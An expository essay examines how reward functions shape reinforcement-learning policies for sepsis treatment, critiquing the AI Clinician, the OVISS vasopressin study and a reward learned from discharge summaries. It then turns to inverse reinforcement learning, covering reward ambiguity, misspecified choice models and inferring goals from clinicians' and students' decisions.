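In sepsis, the immune system's reaction to an infection damages the patient's own organs. Blood vessels widen, blood pressure drops, and the organs may get too little oxygen. Besides treating the infection, doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the blood, and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can harm the heart and blood vessels. Doctors usually aim for a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg, but they disagree about how much fluid to give, when to start vasopressors and how to balance the two.

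Researchers often model sepsis treatment as a choice between 25 actions, combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level of each is none. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) use a typical version in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They divide up to 72 hours around the diagnosis into four-hour steps and describe the patient at each step with 48 variables. The highest fluid level is more than 520 ml in four hours. Their main data come from MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital that much of this research uses.

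### What the standard rewards count

The simplest reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is a positive number if the patient survived and the negative of that number if the patient died. This reward treats a patient who walked home the same as one who left on permanent dialysis. It also gives a learner little information, because most records end in the same number. In the MIMIC data used by Tan and colleagues, 21,493 of the 25,370 patients (85%) survived.

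Many researchers therefore add rewards for changes in the SOFA score and in lactate. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, so the worst total is 24. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. One common version is

$$r_t=c_0\tanh(n_t)+c_1(\text{SOFA}_{t+1}-\text{SOFA}_t)+c_2\tanh(\text{lactate}_{t+1}-\text{lactate}_t)$$

plus a reward for survival at the end. Here $n_t$ is the number of organ systems with at least one point, and the weights $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are negative. With $c_1=-0.1$ and $c_2=-1$, which are invented values, a patient whose SOFA score falls from 10 to 8 while her lactate falls from 4 to 3 earns $0.2+0.76=0.96$ from the two change terms.

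The function $\tanh$ in the formula flattens quickly. It is 0.76 at 1, 0.96 at 2 and practically 1 from 4 upwards, so the penalty for six affected organ systems is hardly larger than the penalty for two. The SOFA changes cancel over time. Without discounting, a patient who goes from 10 to 14 and then to 8 receives the same total from this term as one who improves steadily from 10 to 8, despite the dangerous rise in between. The score also partly measures treatment, because its cardiovascular part rises with the dose of norepinephrine, the vasopressor that doctors normally use first.

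Another reward uses NEWS2, an early-warning score that hospitals calculate from vital signs such as heart rate and breathing rate. In Tan and colleagues' version, the reward at each step is $-\text{NEWS2}/20$, except at the last step, where it is $-1$ for death and 0 for survival. Suppose two patients both have a score of 8 throughout. One survives after 18 steps, for a total reward of $17\times(-0.4)=-6.8$. The other dies at the sixth step, for a total of $5\times(-0.4)-1=-3$. The patient who dies has the higher total because fewer penalties accumulate before death.

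A fourth kind of reward relies on a prediction. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, first trained a model to estimate the probability $f$ that a patient would die within 30 days, given the record so far. The reward for a step is the fall in the logarithm of the odds of death:

$$r=\log\frac{f(o)}{1-f(o)}-\log\frac{f(o')}{1-f(o')}$$

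where $o$ is the record before the step and $o'$ the record after it. If the predicted risk falls from 40% to 20%, the reward is 0.98. If it falls from 4% to 2%, the reward is 0.71, nearly three quarters as much, although the first change would save 20 patients in 100 and the second only 2. A prediction is also not an effect. Patients with normal blood pressure mostly survive, so a model may predict survival whenever the pressure is normal, including when only a large dose of a drug keeps it there. The reward would then pay for the drug whether or not it helped.

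Researchers still combine these elements in different ways. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) uses the frequent but noisy measurements only to rule out poor treatments, then trains the final policy on the main outcome, usually mortality. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark built from patient records, uses a reward based on SOFA with a penalty for vasopressor use, and tracks lactate separately as a safety measure. *medR* (2026) generates 20 candidate reward functions and selects among them, which moves the judgement about what matters into the selection criteria.

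### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician, introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), is now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers reused much of its set-up and inherited its problems. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues assigned each four-hour block of a patient's record to one of 750 states. They used the records to estimate how likely each treatment was to lead from one state to another, then computed the best policy for the resulting model. The reward was $+100$ if the patient was alive after 90 days and $-100$ if not, with hospital mortality used where the 90-day data were missing.

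The policy had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. In a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the policy's. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended low doses of vasopressors for more patients.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the published results, a policy of never giving any drug also had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 models the original team had built.

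A small example shows how this can happen. Of 100 patients, 60 are mildly ill, receive no drugs, and 3 of them die. The other 40 are severely ill, receive drugs, and 16 of them die. Mortality under the doctors' policy is 19%, so with rewards of $\pm100$ for survival and death and no discounting, its value is $81-19=62$. Weighted importance sampling evaluates the zero-drug policy only on patients whose treatment agrees with it, which here means the 60 mild cases, so the estimated value is $95-5=90$. The estimate would still be 90 if withholding drugs killed every severely ill patient.

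The original team agreed with this explanation in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They wrote that the method evaluates a zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, but denied that their own policy had gained in the same way, because it gave more vasopressors than the doctors did. That is a fair defence against the charge that the AI Clinician had learned to do nothing. It doesn't show that the patients who happened to get the recommended doses were as ill as the rest, and the zero-drug result shows how wrong the estimate can be when they are less ill.

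The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues objected that a reward based only on survival ignores short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure, so the policy might never learn to use vasopressors to raise blood pressure and might give them to patients whose pressure was normal. They rebuilt the system with data from 5,366 patients who had received both drugs, and showed one patient whose pressure stayed below 65 for hours while their version recommended nothing. Komorowski and colleagues, who had chosen 90-day survival because it is what matters to patients, replied that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and different patients, and had shown only one case. They also cited randomised trials in which different blood-pressure targets made no difference to mortality, and others in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation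 but worsened survival.

On this point the trials support the original team. A reward for good blood pressure would have trained the policy to produce good blood pressure rather than recovery. But a single reward at the end of each stay makes it hard to learn which doses helped, and the team later added some intermediate rewards. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with clinical experts to define four hazardous situations, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, or the maximum vasopressor dose to one with high blood pressure. They subtracted 30 points from the reward for each such decision, a figure they found by trial and error.

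Across 984,269 data points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original policy 20,079 and the retrained policy 18,929. The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressors more often. However, some of the doctors' hazardous decisions were probably deliberate. In 54% of the cases with very low blood pressure, the doctors had given no vasopressor and little or no fluid. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that, despite their exclusions, the data will include some dying patients whose low blood pressure the doctors had left untreated. A penalty for leaving low blood pressure untreated counts those decisions as mistakes.

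### How much the doses depend on the reward

Lu and colleagues tested how much recommended doses depend on design choices that researchers could reasonably make differently. They applied a widely used type of deep reinforcement learning to the records of 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC. Their baseline used one-hour steps and the reward for lowering predicted mortality. They then changed one element at a time and counted how often each policy recommended each dose for the same test patients. They compared doses rather than estimates of each policy's value because those estimates can be noisy and biased.

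For the reward experiment, the researchers replaced predicted mortality with a long-term reward given once, at the end. For a patient who lived at least a year, the reward is $\log(1+(24-Y)/C)$, where $Y$ is the SOFA score at the end of the stay and $C$ is a constant they varied. For a patient who died after $H$ hours, it is $\log(1+H/8760)$, where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. With every long-term reward, the learned policy recommended high doses of fluid more often than the baseline policy did. With $C=100$, it recommended the highest fluid level 40% of the time. The baseline policy recommended that level about 13% of the time, and the doctors gave it 10% of the time.

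With $C=100$, the printed formula gives many patients who die a higher reward than any survivor, although Lu and colleagues say that a large $C$ means only survival time counts. A survivor can earn at most $\log(1.24)\approx0.22$, while a patient who dies after six months earns $\log(1.5)\approx0.41$. Anyone who dies between about three months and a year after admission earns more than every survivor. This may be a misprint. If the researchers did train on this formula, the policy with $C=100$ was learning from the wrong reward, and the dose counts would not have shown the error.

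Choices other than the reward also affected the policy. When the description of the patient left out earlier treatment, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every step, whereas the baseline recommended none 40% of the time and the doctors had given none 84% of the time. A plausible explanation is that a learner without information about past doses can't learn that they add up to harm. But even retraining the baseline with different random starting numbers moved the share of steps without vasopressors between 27% and 48%, and the estimated values of these policies were similar.

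This randomness also weakens the comparison of rewards. One run out of five represents each reward. The long-term rewards gave less stable results than the baseline, and Lu and colleagues had to select the runs for those rewards by a different criterion. Some of the difference in doses may therefore be due to chance. The experiment is still good evidence that a researcher who trains one policy with one reward and reports its doses as optimal could easily have reported quite different doses.

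### OVISS and the price of norepinephrine

The OVISS study (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, *JAMA*) applied the same approach to the narrower question of when to start vasopressin. Guidelines suggest adding this second vasopressor when norepinephrine does not raise blood pressure enough, but there is little evidence from trials on when to start it. The study used the records of 14,453 patients who were already receiving norepinephrine. The researchers trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on the rest, including 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The policy's only decision each hour was whether to start vasopressin.

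The reward was a weighted sum of hospital mortality and changes in lactate, mean arterial pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. In the 227 hospitals, the resulting rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose (median 0.20 versus 0.37 µg per kilogram per minute). In hours when the doctors' decision agreed with the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

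Rewarding a lower norepinephrine dose favours vasopressin by construction. Suppose a patient has a pressure of 65 on norepinephrine alone. The doctor adds vasopressin, the pressure rises, and the nurse turns the norepinephrine down until the pressure is back at 65. The patient is no better, but the norepinephrine part of the reward has gone up. The SOFA part may go up too, because the standard score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. None of the five parts penalises vasopressin itself.

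Two arguments support the reward. First, using less norepinephrine may benefit patients, because high doses can disturb the heart's rhythm or its blood supply, and Kalimouttou and colleagues cite earlier trials in which vasopressin reduced the need for norepinephrine. Second, the rule had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions on each of the reward's five parts. The difference was largest for norepinephrine dose (35) but nearly as large for mortality (29), and the confidence intervals overlap. If the rule had only swapped one drug for the other, we would not expect a higher value on the mortality part, unless that estimate has the same bias as the one for the zero-drug policy.

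The most direct test would be to remove the norepinephrine part from the reward and retrain the policy, but the article doesn't list this among its sensitivity analyses. The closest analysis gave all five parts the same weight, and the results were no longer statistically significant. This is inconclusive, because the norepinephrine part was still in the reward and a non-significant result can come from an imprecise estimate as well as from the absence of an effect. But it does mean that the main finding depends on weights the researchers chose.

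The result depends on other settings as well. It was also not significant with two-hour steps. When the discount factor was 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. With hourly steps, a death 48 hours away counts for 62% of its full weight at 0.99 but only 9% at 0.95, so the policy trained at 0.95 learned mostly from the short-term measurements.

### A reward learned from discharge summaries

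When a patient leaves hospital or dies, a doctor writes a summary of the stay. Tan and colleagues used these summaries to avoid choosing weights for laboratory values. They gave each one to a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, with instructions to score the patient's whole course from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Survived with a good recovery |
| 4 | Survived, with significant continuing illness |
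| 3 | Survived with a very poor outcome, such as new permanent dialysis or a move to hospice care |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely unavoidable decline |
| 1 | Died suddenly or early, with something that doctors might have been able to change |

The model also gave each summary a relevance score $\eta$ between 0 and 1 for how much it reveals about sepsis treatment. The researchers then formed pairs of patients with different scores and trained a neural network to give every step a reward, so that the better-scored patient in each pair would have the higher total. For patients $i$ and $j$ with scores $y_i>y_j$ and reward totals $R_i$ and $R_j$, the loss is

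$$\Delta\,\eta_i\eta_j\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\,m-(R_i-R_j)}\big),\qquad \Delta=y_i-y_j,\quad m=m_0+\alpha\Delta$$

The margin $m$ sets how far apart the totals should be, and it grows with the difference in scores. A separate term keeps the step rewards small. If one patient has score 5 and relevance 0.9, another has score 2 and relevance 0.8, and $m$ is 1.5, the loss is $3\times0.72\times\log(1+e^{0.5})\approx2.10$ when their totals differ by 1 and 0.17 when they differ by 4. Training therefore pushes the totals apart.

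As with the tutoring data, the records constrain the step rewards only through their totals, and here they indicate only how patients' totals should compare, not what the totals should be. After training, the researchers clip each step reward and pass it through $\tanh$ to keep it between $-1$ and 1. This preserves the order of individual step rewards but can change how patients rank by total reward, which further weakens the connection to the data. For example, step rewards of 3 and 0 have a higher total than 1 and 1, but after $\tanh$ the totals are 1.00 and 1.52.

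Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries with the same instructions. The model gave exactly the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. On a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect), the figures were 0.910 between the model and a clinician and 0.917 between two clinicians. So the model scores a summary about as a clinician would. This comparison doesn't test whether the scale itself is good, because the model and the clinicians all used the same one.

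### What the scale values

The scale ranks a slow death above a sudden one because a sudden death that doctors might have prevented is a worse result for the treatment than a death that nobody could have prevented. But a policy can't change how ill a patient was on arrival. It can change how long she takes to die, and the scale rates it higher if a patient who would have died on the second day dies in the third week with several failed organs, a ranking many patients and families would disagree with. Tan and colleagues set a minimum difference in scores for a pair, so the two kinds of death may never have been compared directly. The preference would still enter through the margin, which requires a larger gap between a 5 and a 1 than between a 5 and a 2.

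In training, every survivor, even one with catastrophic brain damage, ranks above every patient who died. A patient who chooses hospice care gets a 3, the same as one who goes home newly dependent on permanent dialysis. But Tan and colleagues evaluate their policies on a separate scale for where patients go after discharge, which ranks hospice equal to death in hospital, in the lowest place.

The summary covers the whole hospital stay, while the policy learns from at most 72 hours of it. The doctor who writes the summary already knows how the stay ended, and may write that a patient responded well to fluids if she recovered, but describe the same two days as the start of a decline if she died. Two patients with identical first days and treatment can therefore get very different scores because of something that happened two weeks later, such as a second infection.

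Because the summaries are written with hindsight, they are a more detailed record of the outcome, not independent evidence that a particular treatment worked. Hindsight alone does not make them worse than the usual outcome, survival, which also depends on later events. Hindsight also weakens one check on the learned reward, its correlation with where patients went after discharge. This correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.41 for a reward based on survival alone, but the language model had instructions on how to interpret the discharge destination, so part of the correlation was built in.

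### Why value estimates under different rewards cannot be compared

Tan and colleagues trained four policies with the same algorithm and settings, each on a different reward: their own, survival alone, SOFA and lactate, and NEWS2. They did not rank the policies by estimated value, a comparison they call ill-posed.

Suppose that under policy A 20% of patients die and the SOFA score falls by 4 points on average, while under policy B 18% die and the score falls by 3. If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, A is worth 60 and B is worth 64. If the reward is one point for each point the SOFA score falls, A is worth 4 and B is worth 3. B is therefore better under the first reward and A under the second. B's 64 can't be compared with A's 4, because the two rewards are in different units with no conversion between them. Multiplying a reward by ten would also multiply a policy's value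 by ten without changing any doses.

The retrained AI Clinician had an estimated value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy, but its reward included the new penalties. Festor and colleagues note that the estimate depends directly on the reward, so a lower number was to be expected. The figures also look odd next to the recorded mortality. If the scale was still $\pm100$, a value of 99.5 means that only about one patient in 400 would die, and the doctors' value of 0 means that half of their patients did. But mortality in the original AI Clinician's data was 22.5%, which corresponds to a value of about 55 before discounting.

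Comparing a policy with doctors under the policy's own training reward has a similar weakness. The algorithm searched for the policy with the highest return under that reward, which the doctors were not trying to maximise, so a higher score for the policy shows at best that the optimisation worked. In OVISS, the rule's advantage of 31 points in expected reward is evidence of this kind, and it would probably have been positive for a badly chosen reward too. Researchers could instead score all the policies on the same outcome, such as survival. This removes the problem of units, but it favours a policy trained on that outcome, and the estimate still depends on the few patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have.

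### Agreement with doctors as a test

The usual alternative is to check whether patients did better when their doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, describes an early version in which researchers plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses and found it lowest where the two matched. Tan and colleagues calculated each patient's average distance from a policy's advice and estimated how outcomes changed as that distance grew, adjusting for age, initial severity and other illnesses. The table shows the change in outcomes for each standard deviation increase in distance. Each policy is named after its reward.

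| Outcome | Discharge summaries | SOFA and lactate | Survival only | NEWS2 | Random advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of death, multiplied by | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.36 | 0.99 |
| Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | −0.84 | −0.64 | −0.62 | −0.49 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock ended | +7.8 | +5.4 | +5.1 | +6.5 | −4.2 |
| Discharge destination, 0 to 7 | −0.47 | −0.38 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.06 |
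| Fluid per step, ml | +61 | +17 | +18 | +32 | +15 |
| Vasopressor per step, µg | +4.9 | +3.8 | +3.6 | +1.8 | +0.9 |

The policy based on discharge summaries did about as well on mortality as those based on survival and on SOFA, and it had the best results on every other outcome. The pattern was broadly the same in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

However, doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, so the zero-drug policy would also do well on this test. A patient's distance from that policy is the amount of treatment she received, so the patients farthest from it were the most ill. Adjusting for severity at the start only partly solves this, because first-day measurements do not show that a patient got worse on the second day and received higher doses as a result.

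Four of the six outcomes also depend by definition on the drugs given. Two are simply fluid use and vasopressor use. A day counts as free of organ support only if the patient received no vasopressor, and shock counts as over only once vasopressors have stopped. The policy trained on summaries recommended minimal treatment for less severely ill patients. For these patients, a large distance from the policy mostly means that doctors gave a lot of treatment, so we would expect distance to go with more drugs, more days of support and longer shock. The policy's clearest advantages are on these outcomes. They may reflect better treatment, but a policy that merely recommended low doses would show the same pattern.

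The random policy in the last column is a check, and Tan and colleagues describe its results as weak or inconsistent. But distance from its advice, which contains no medical knowledge, still predicted how patients fared. Being far from random advice went with 4.2 fewer hours of shock, an effect nearly as large as some of those for the trained policies and in the opposite direction. This may be because a dose chosen at random from five levels is on average 2 levels away from no drug, but only 1.2 levels away from the middle dose. Patients who needed no drugs are therefore far from random advice, and they also recover quickly. In Amsterdam, being far from random advice went with 27% higher odds of death, possibly because the highest dose is also 2 levels away on average and patients there may have received high doses more often.

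Averaging can also hide disagreement. Komorowski and colleagues point out that in the original plots for the AI Clinician, a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as having received the recommended amount.

The test in OVISS is stronger because it adjusts for the patient's condition hour by hour. It still can't adjust for factors missing from the records, such as the source of the infection or how soon doctors treated it. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor could account for the whole result if it were associated with both agreement and death by a ratio of about 1.46, which is not an especially strong association in intensive care. They also tested an outcome that the rule should not affect, whether a death fell in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. They read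 this as no association, but the estimate is almost as far from 1 as the main result is, so the check offers limited reassurance.

Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. OVISS would suit such a trial better than the AI Clinician would, because it concerns a single decision about a drug that doctors already use. Researchers could randomly assign patients to receive either vasopressin according to the rule or usual care, and compare deaths between the groups. The result would not depend on the weight given to norepinephrine in the reward, or on which patients doctors had judged most ill.

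## Clinicians' and students' choices as evidence of their goals

In most of the sepsis research, doctors' decisions served as a benchmark for the learned policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such decisions as evidence about the reward. If a doctor gave a vasopressor when she could have waited, she presumably thought waiting was worse. From many such decisions, researchers can infer the weights for lactate or norepinephrine instead of choosing them. But they must assume how goals lead to choices, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

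### From choice frequencies to a reward

Most current methods assume that people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. This is also the starting point of *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026). The probability that a person in situation $s$ takes action $a$ is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{q(a,s)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{q(a',s)/\tau}},\qquad q(a,s)=r(a,s)+\gamma\,v(a,s)$$

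where $v$ is the value the person can expect afterwards. The temperature $\tau$ measures how random the choices are. Near zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and at a very high temperature she picks almost at random.

The randomness has two common interpretations. Economists usually assume that the person always takes the best action, based partly on things missing from the record, such as how a patient looked. Machine learning researchers usually assume that varied behaviour has some value of its own. Both assumptions lead to the same formula, so the choices alone aren't enough to tell whether a doctor who departed from her usual treatment made a mistake or knew something that nobody wrote down.

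Suppose a doctor saw 100 similar patients, gave 80 of them a vasopressor and waited with the other 20. Ignore later consequences and set $\tau=1$. If $d$ is the reward for the drug minus the reward for waiting, the probability of giving the drug is $p=1/(1+e^{-d})$, and the log-likelihood of the record is

$$80\log p+20\log(1-p)$$

The log-likelihood is $-51.3$ for $d=1$ and $-52.7$ for $d=2$. It is highest, at $-50.0$, when $p$ equals the observed frequency of 0.8, so the estimate is $d=\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$. This number has no natural unit and measures how much better the drug seemed relative to the randomness in the doctor's choices.

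If the doctor thinks ahead, 1.39 is the difference in $q$, not in the immediate reward. Compared with waiting, the drug might have an immediate reward 0.5 lower, because it strains the heart, and a later benefit 1.89 higher. To separate the two, a researcher needs to know how each action changes the patient's condition and how much the doctor discounts the future. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because choices alone don't reveal it.

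### Careless doctors and doctors with a protocol

The same 80 and 20 decisions can support very different conclusions about what the doctor values.

| Assumption about the doctor | Estimated difference $d$ |
|---|---|
| Standard model, $\tau=1$ | 1.39 |
| More random choices, $\tau=3$ | 4.16 |
| Flips a coin in 30% of cases, otherwise standard | 2.56 |
| Follows a hospital protocol | Any value |

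In the third row, the coin flips account for 15 of the 80 vasopressor decisions and 15 of the 20 decisions to wait. Removing them leaves 65 vasopressor decisions and 5 decisions to wait, and $\log(65/5)=\log 13\approx2.56$.

The last row would apply if the hospital required a vasopressor whenever blood pressure was below 65, and 80 of the patients had blood pressure that low. A doctor who obeyed the rule would have made the same 100 decisions whatever she valued, so every $d$ would have the same likelihood. A researcher who didn't know about the rule might add blood pressure to the description of the situation. The data would then show the doctor always giving the drug below 65 and never above it, and the estimated reward differences would grow without limit, because no finite difference produces a probability of exactly 1. At best, these estimates would reflect the goals of the people who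 wrote the protocol.

An unknown temperature does little harm if it is constant, because it only rescales the doctor's rewards. But doctors probably choose more erratically at the end of a night shift or when a case is confusing. Under the standard model, these choices would imply that the options were about equally good, so the inferred rewards would understate how much the choice mattered in the hard cases.

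### Different rewards behind the same choices

Van der Laan and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit the record equally well if the model of choice is right. Starting from the true reward, one can add any amount $c(s)$ that depends on the current situation and subtract the discounted amount expected in the next one:

$$r'(a,s)=r(a,s)+c(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(s')\mid a,s\big]$$

This is the potential shaping that also left the tutoring rewards ambiguous. Over a whole sequence of steps, the formula adds back at each step what it subtracted at the previous one, so only $c(s_0)$ remains. No policy can change that amount, because the first choice comes after $s_0$, so the difference in value between any two policies is the same for all these rewards.

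One such reward is the logarithm of the choice probabilities. In the example, it gives $\log0.8\approx-0.22$ to the drug and $\log0.2\approx-1.61$ to waiting, which again differ by 1.39. Researchers can use it to compare policies without determining the true reward, but only while actions have the same effects as before. If a new drug changes how patients respond, the added and subtracted amounts no longer cancel, and rewards that used to be equivalent may favour different policies.

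To get a single reward, researchers add a normalisation. The simplest way is to pick an anchor action, such as giving no drug, and set its reward to zero in every situation. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this by fixing the average reward of a reference policy instead. Setting the reward for "no drug" to zero means that leaving a dying patient untreated has the same immediate reward as leaving a recovering one untreated. This doesn't affect the choice of doses in the same hospital, but the resulting rewards don't show how bad doctors consider each condition to be.

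Ng and Russell described this kind of ambiguity in 2000, in one of the field's first papers. They made the stricter assumption that people always choose the best action, which also allows the all-zero reward to fit. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), early methods dealt with the ambiguity by picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. They picked it by convention, so the fact that it was selected is not a finding about the person.

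Observing people in several environments is a better way to infer their goals, where possible. A student who always picks worked examples may want to understand the material or may want to finish early. If the tutor made worked examples slower than solving problems, the two goals would lead to different choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of transitions removes this ambiguity, except for the reward's scale and a constant. Logs rarely contain close to that much variation, since a hospital can't change how the human body works.

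### Telling goals from biases

People also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observed policy is $\pi=p(R)$. They assume the researcher knows the policy perfectly, so no further data could help. They then prove that every reward is compatible with every policy, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores rewards and always produces $\pi$.

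Such planners look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. The main result is that this preference doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Three absurd explanations are hardly longer than this minimum:

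- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for anything else, and the person maximises it.
- The reward is $-1$ for whatever the person did, and the person minimises it.

A realistic account must specify both the goals and a long list of biases, so it is probably longer. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner gives another explanation of about the same length as the realistic one, in which the person wants the opposite of what she really wants but acts against that goal. The two explanations predict identical behaviour in every environment, so observing her in more environments can't rule out the reversed one. However, program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They present parts of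 the argument as semi-formal, for "reasonable" languages.

Under this result, people can still infer goals from behaviour, but some of the assumptions they need must come from outside the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions. In a hospital, few people would object to assuming that doctors don't want their patients to die, and that already excludes the reversed reward. It is harder to tell whether a doctor who gives a lot of fluid cares a great deal about blood pressure or picked up the habit in training, because no equally obvious assumption decides between the two. The standard model treats errors as random, so it counts a mistake that she repeats with every patient as a preference.

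### Wrong models of choice

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate say it is well known that the standard models of choice are wrong in most applications, and they ask how much error a method can tolerate. They cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on one common error, which is to assume the wrong set of options was available to the person choosing. For instance, if a hospital had run out of vasopressin, a researcher who assumed it was available would conclude that the doctors disliked it.

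Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that for a very wide class of models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy, the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one.

The ambiguity described above shows how this can happen with discounting. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 and the researcher assumes 0.91. The inferred reward may then contain the term $c(s)-0.91\,c(s')$, which doesn't affect the predicted choices however large $c$ is. Under the true discount factor, the terms no longer cancel exactly and leave a penalty of $0.01\,c(s')$ at every step. If $c$ is 500 in some situation, a policy trained on this reward loses 5 points each time it enters that situation, although the person had nothing against it. An anchor action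 or a preference for small rewards should limit this particular error. The theorem is about guarantees, so a given estimate may still be good, but the choices alone can't assure us that it is.

Researchers can make the model of choice more realistic in two main ways. They can build in specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the preferences, or they can try to learn the biases from data. Both still need outside assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a method that either assumes people behave much as the standard model predicts or learns from cases where people's goals are known. For example, a researcher could ask students to finish as fast as possible, record how they fall short, and correct for the same mistakes in ordinary sessions. This would help only if students make the same mistakes when they set their own goals.

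### Inferring clinicians' rewards in intensive care

In *Statistical Methods for Missing Data and Composite Outcomes in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2023) applied inverse reinforcement learning to the MIMIC-III intensive-care records to infer from clinicians' decisions how to combine several outcomes, instead of leaving that choice to a designer. Her method, IQRL, estimates a reward and the value of each action together from the records. A variant allows for clinicians with different strategies, and Wang used it to compare reward weights across types of intensive-care unit.

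In simulations with a known reward, Wang could measure how well the recovered reward correlated with it. The hospital records contain no true reward, so Wang checked whether the method predicted clinicians' actions in records held out from training. This tests the policy but can't distinguish the true reward from equivalent ones, because they all predict the same actions. Wang also plotted how the inferred reward changes for an otherwise average patient as blood acidity or carbon dioxide varies. Doctors could judge whether these curves look sensible, but their shape partly depends on which equivalent reward the method returns, because the added amount $c(s)$ can also depend on acidity.

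### Students with different goals

The group behind the North Carolina probability tutor has produced a longer line of work. In several semesters, the students themselves chose among the tutor's three formats. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) uses these choices to train policies.

The basic method, energy-based distribution matching (EDM), trains a network to score each action in each situation, and an action's probability rises exponentially with its score. Training raises the scores of actions students took. It also trains the network to distinguish situations students reached from ones it generates itself, which is meant to keep the policy close to familiar situations without trying it on anyone. EDM produces a policy and leaves any reward behind it implicit.

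EDM assumes that all students have the same goals. EM-EDM instead sorts students into groups and trains one policy for each. It alternates between estimating the probability that each student belongs to each group and retraining the policies using those probabilities. Suppose a student solves two problems alone and then studies a worked example. The current policy for group A chooses "solve" with probability 0.8 and "study" with probability 0.1, while the policy for group B has 0.3 and 0.5. Her choices have probability $0.8\times0.8\times0.1=0.064$ under A and $0.3\times0.3\times0.5=0.045$ under B. If the groups are equally large, she belongs to A with probability 0.59. The method then retrains both policies, giving her choices a weight of 0.59 for A and 0.41 for B, and repeats both steps until the group memberships stabilise.

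Islam compared how often the methods correctly predicted which of the three options a student chose. One test used held-out students from the same semesters as the training data, and the other used students from a later semester.

| Method | Same semesters | Trained on 2021, tested on 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 35.4% | 32.8% |
| CQL, a reward-based policy | 37.6% | 32.1% |
| EDM | 73.7% | 66.9% |
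| EM-EDM | 79.5% | 74.5% |

The gap between plain imitation and EDM is suspiciously large, given that imitation is one of the two parts of EDM's training objective. The baseline may have trained badly. The gap between EDM and EM-EDM is more relevant. Islam assigned the 2022 students to the groups found in 2021. The formula for assigning a student to a group uses that student's own choices, so if the predictions relied on it, EM-EDM had already used the choices it was supposed to predict.

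The groups consist of students who behave alike, though Islam describes them as students with different reward functions. Two students who both want to learn may choose differently because one of them knows herself better. The groups were also small. The 24 students from 2021 fell into five groups, two of which had two members each.

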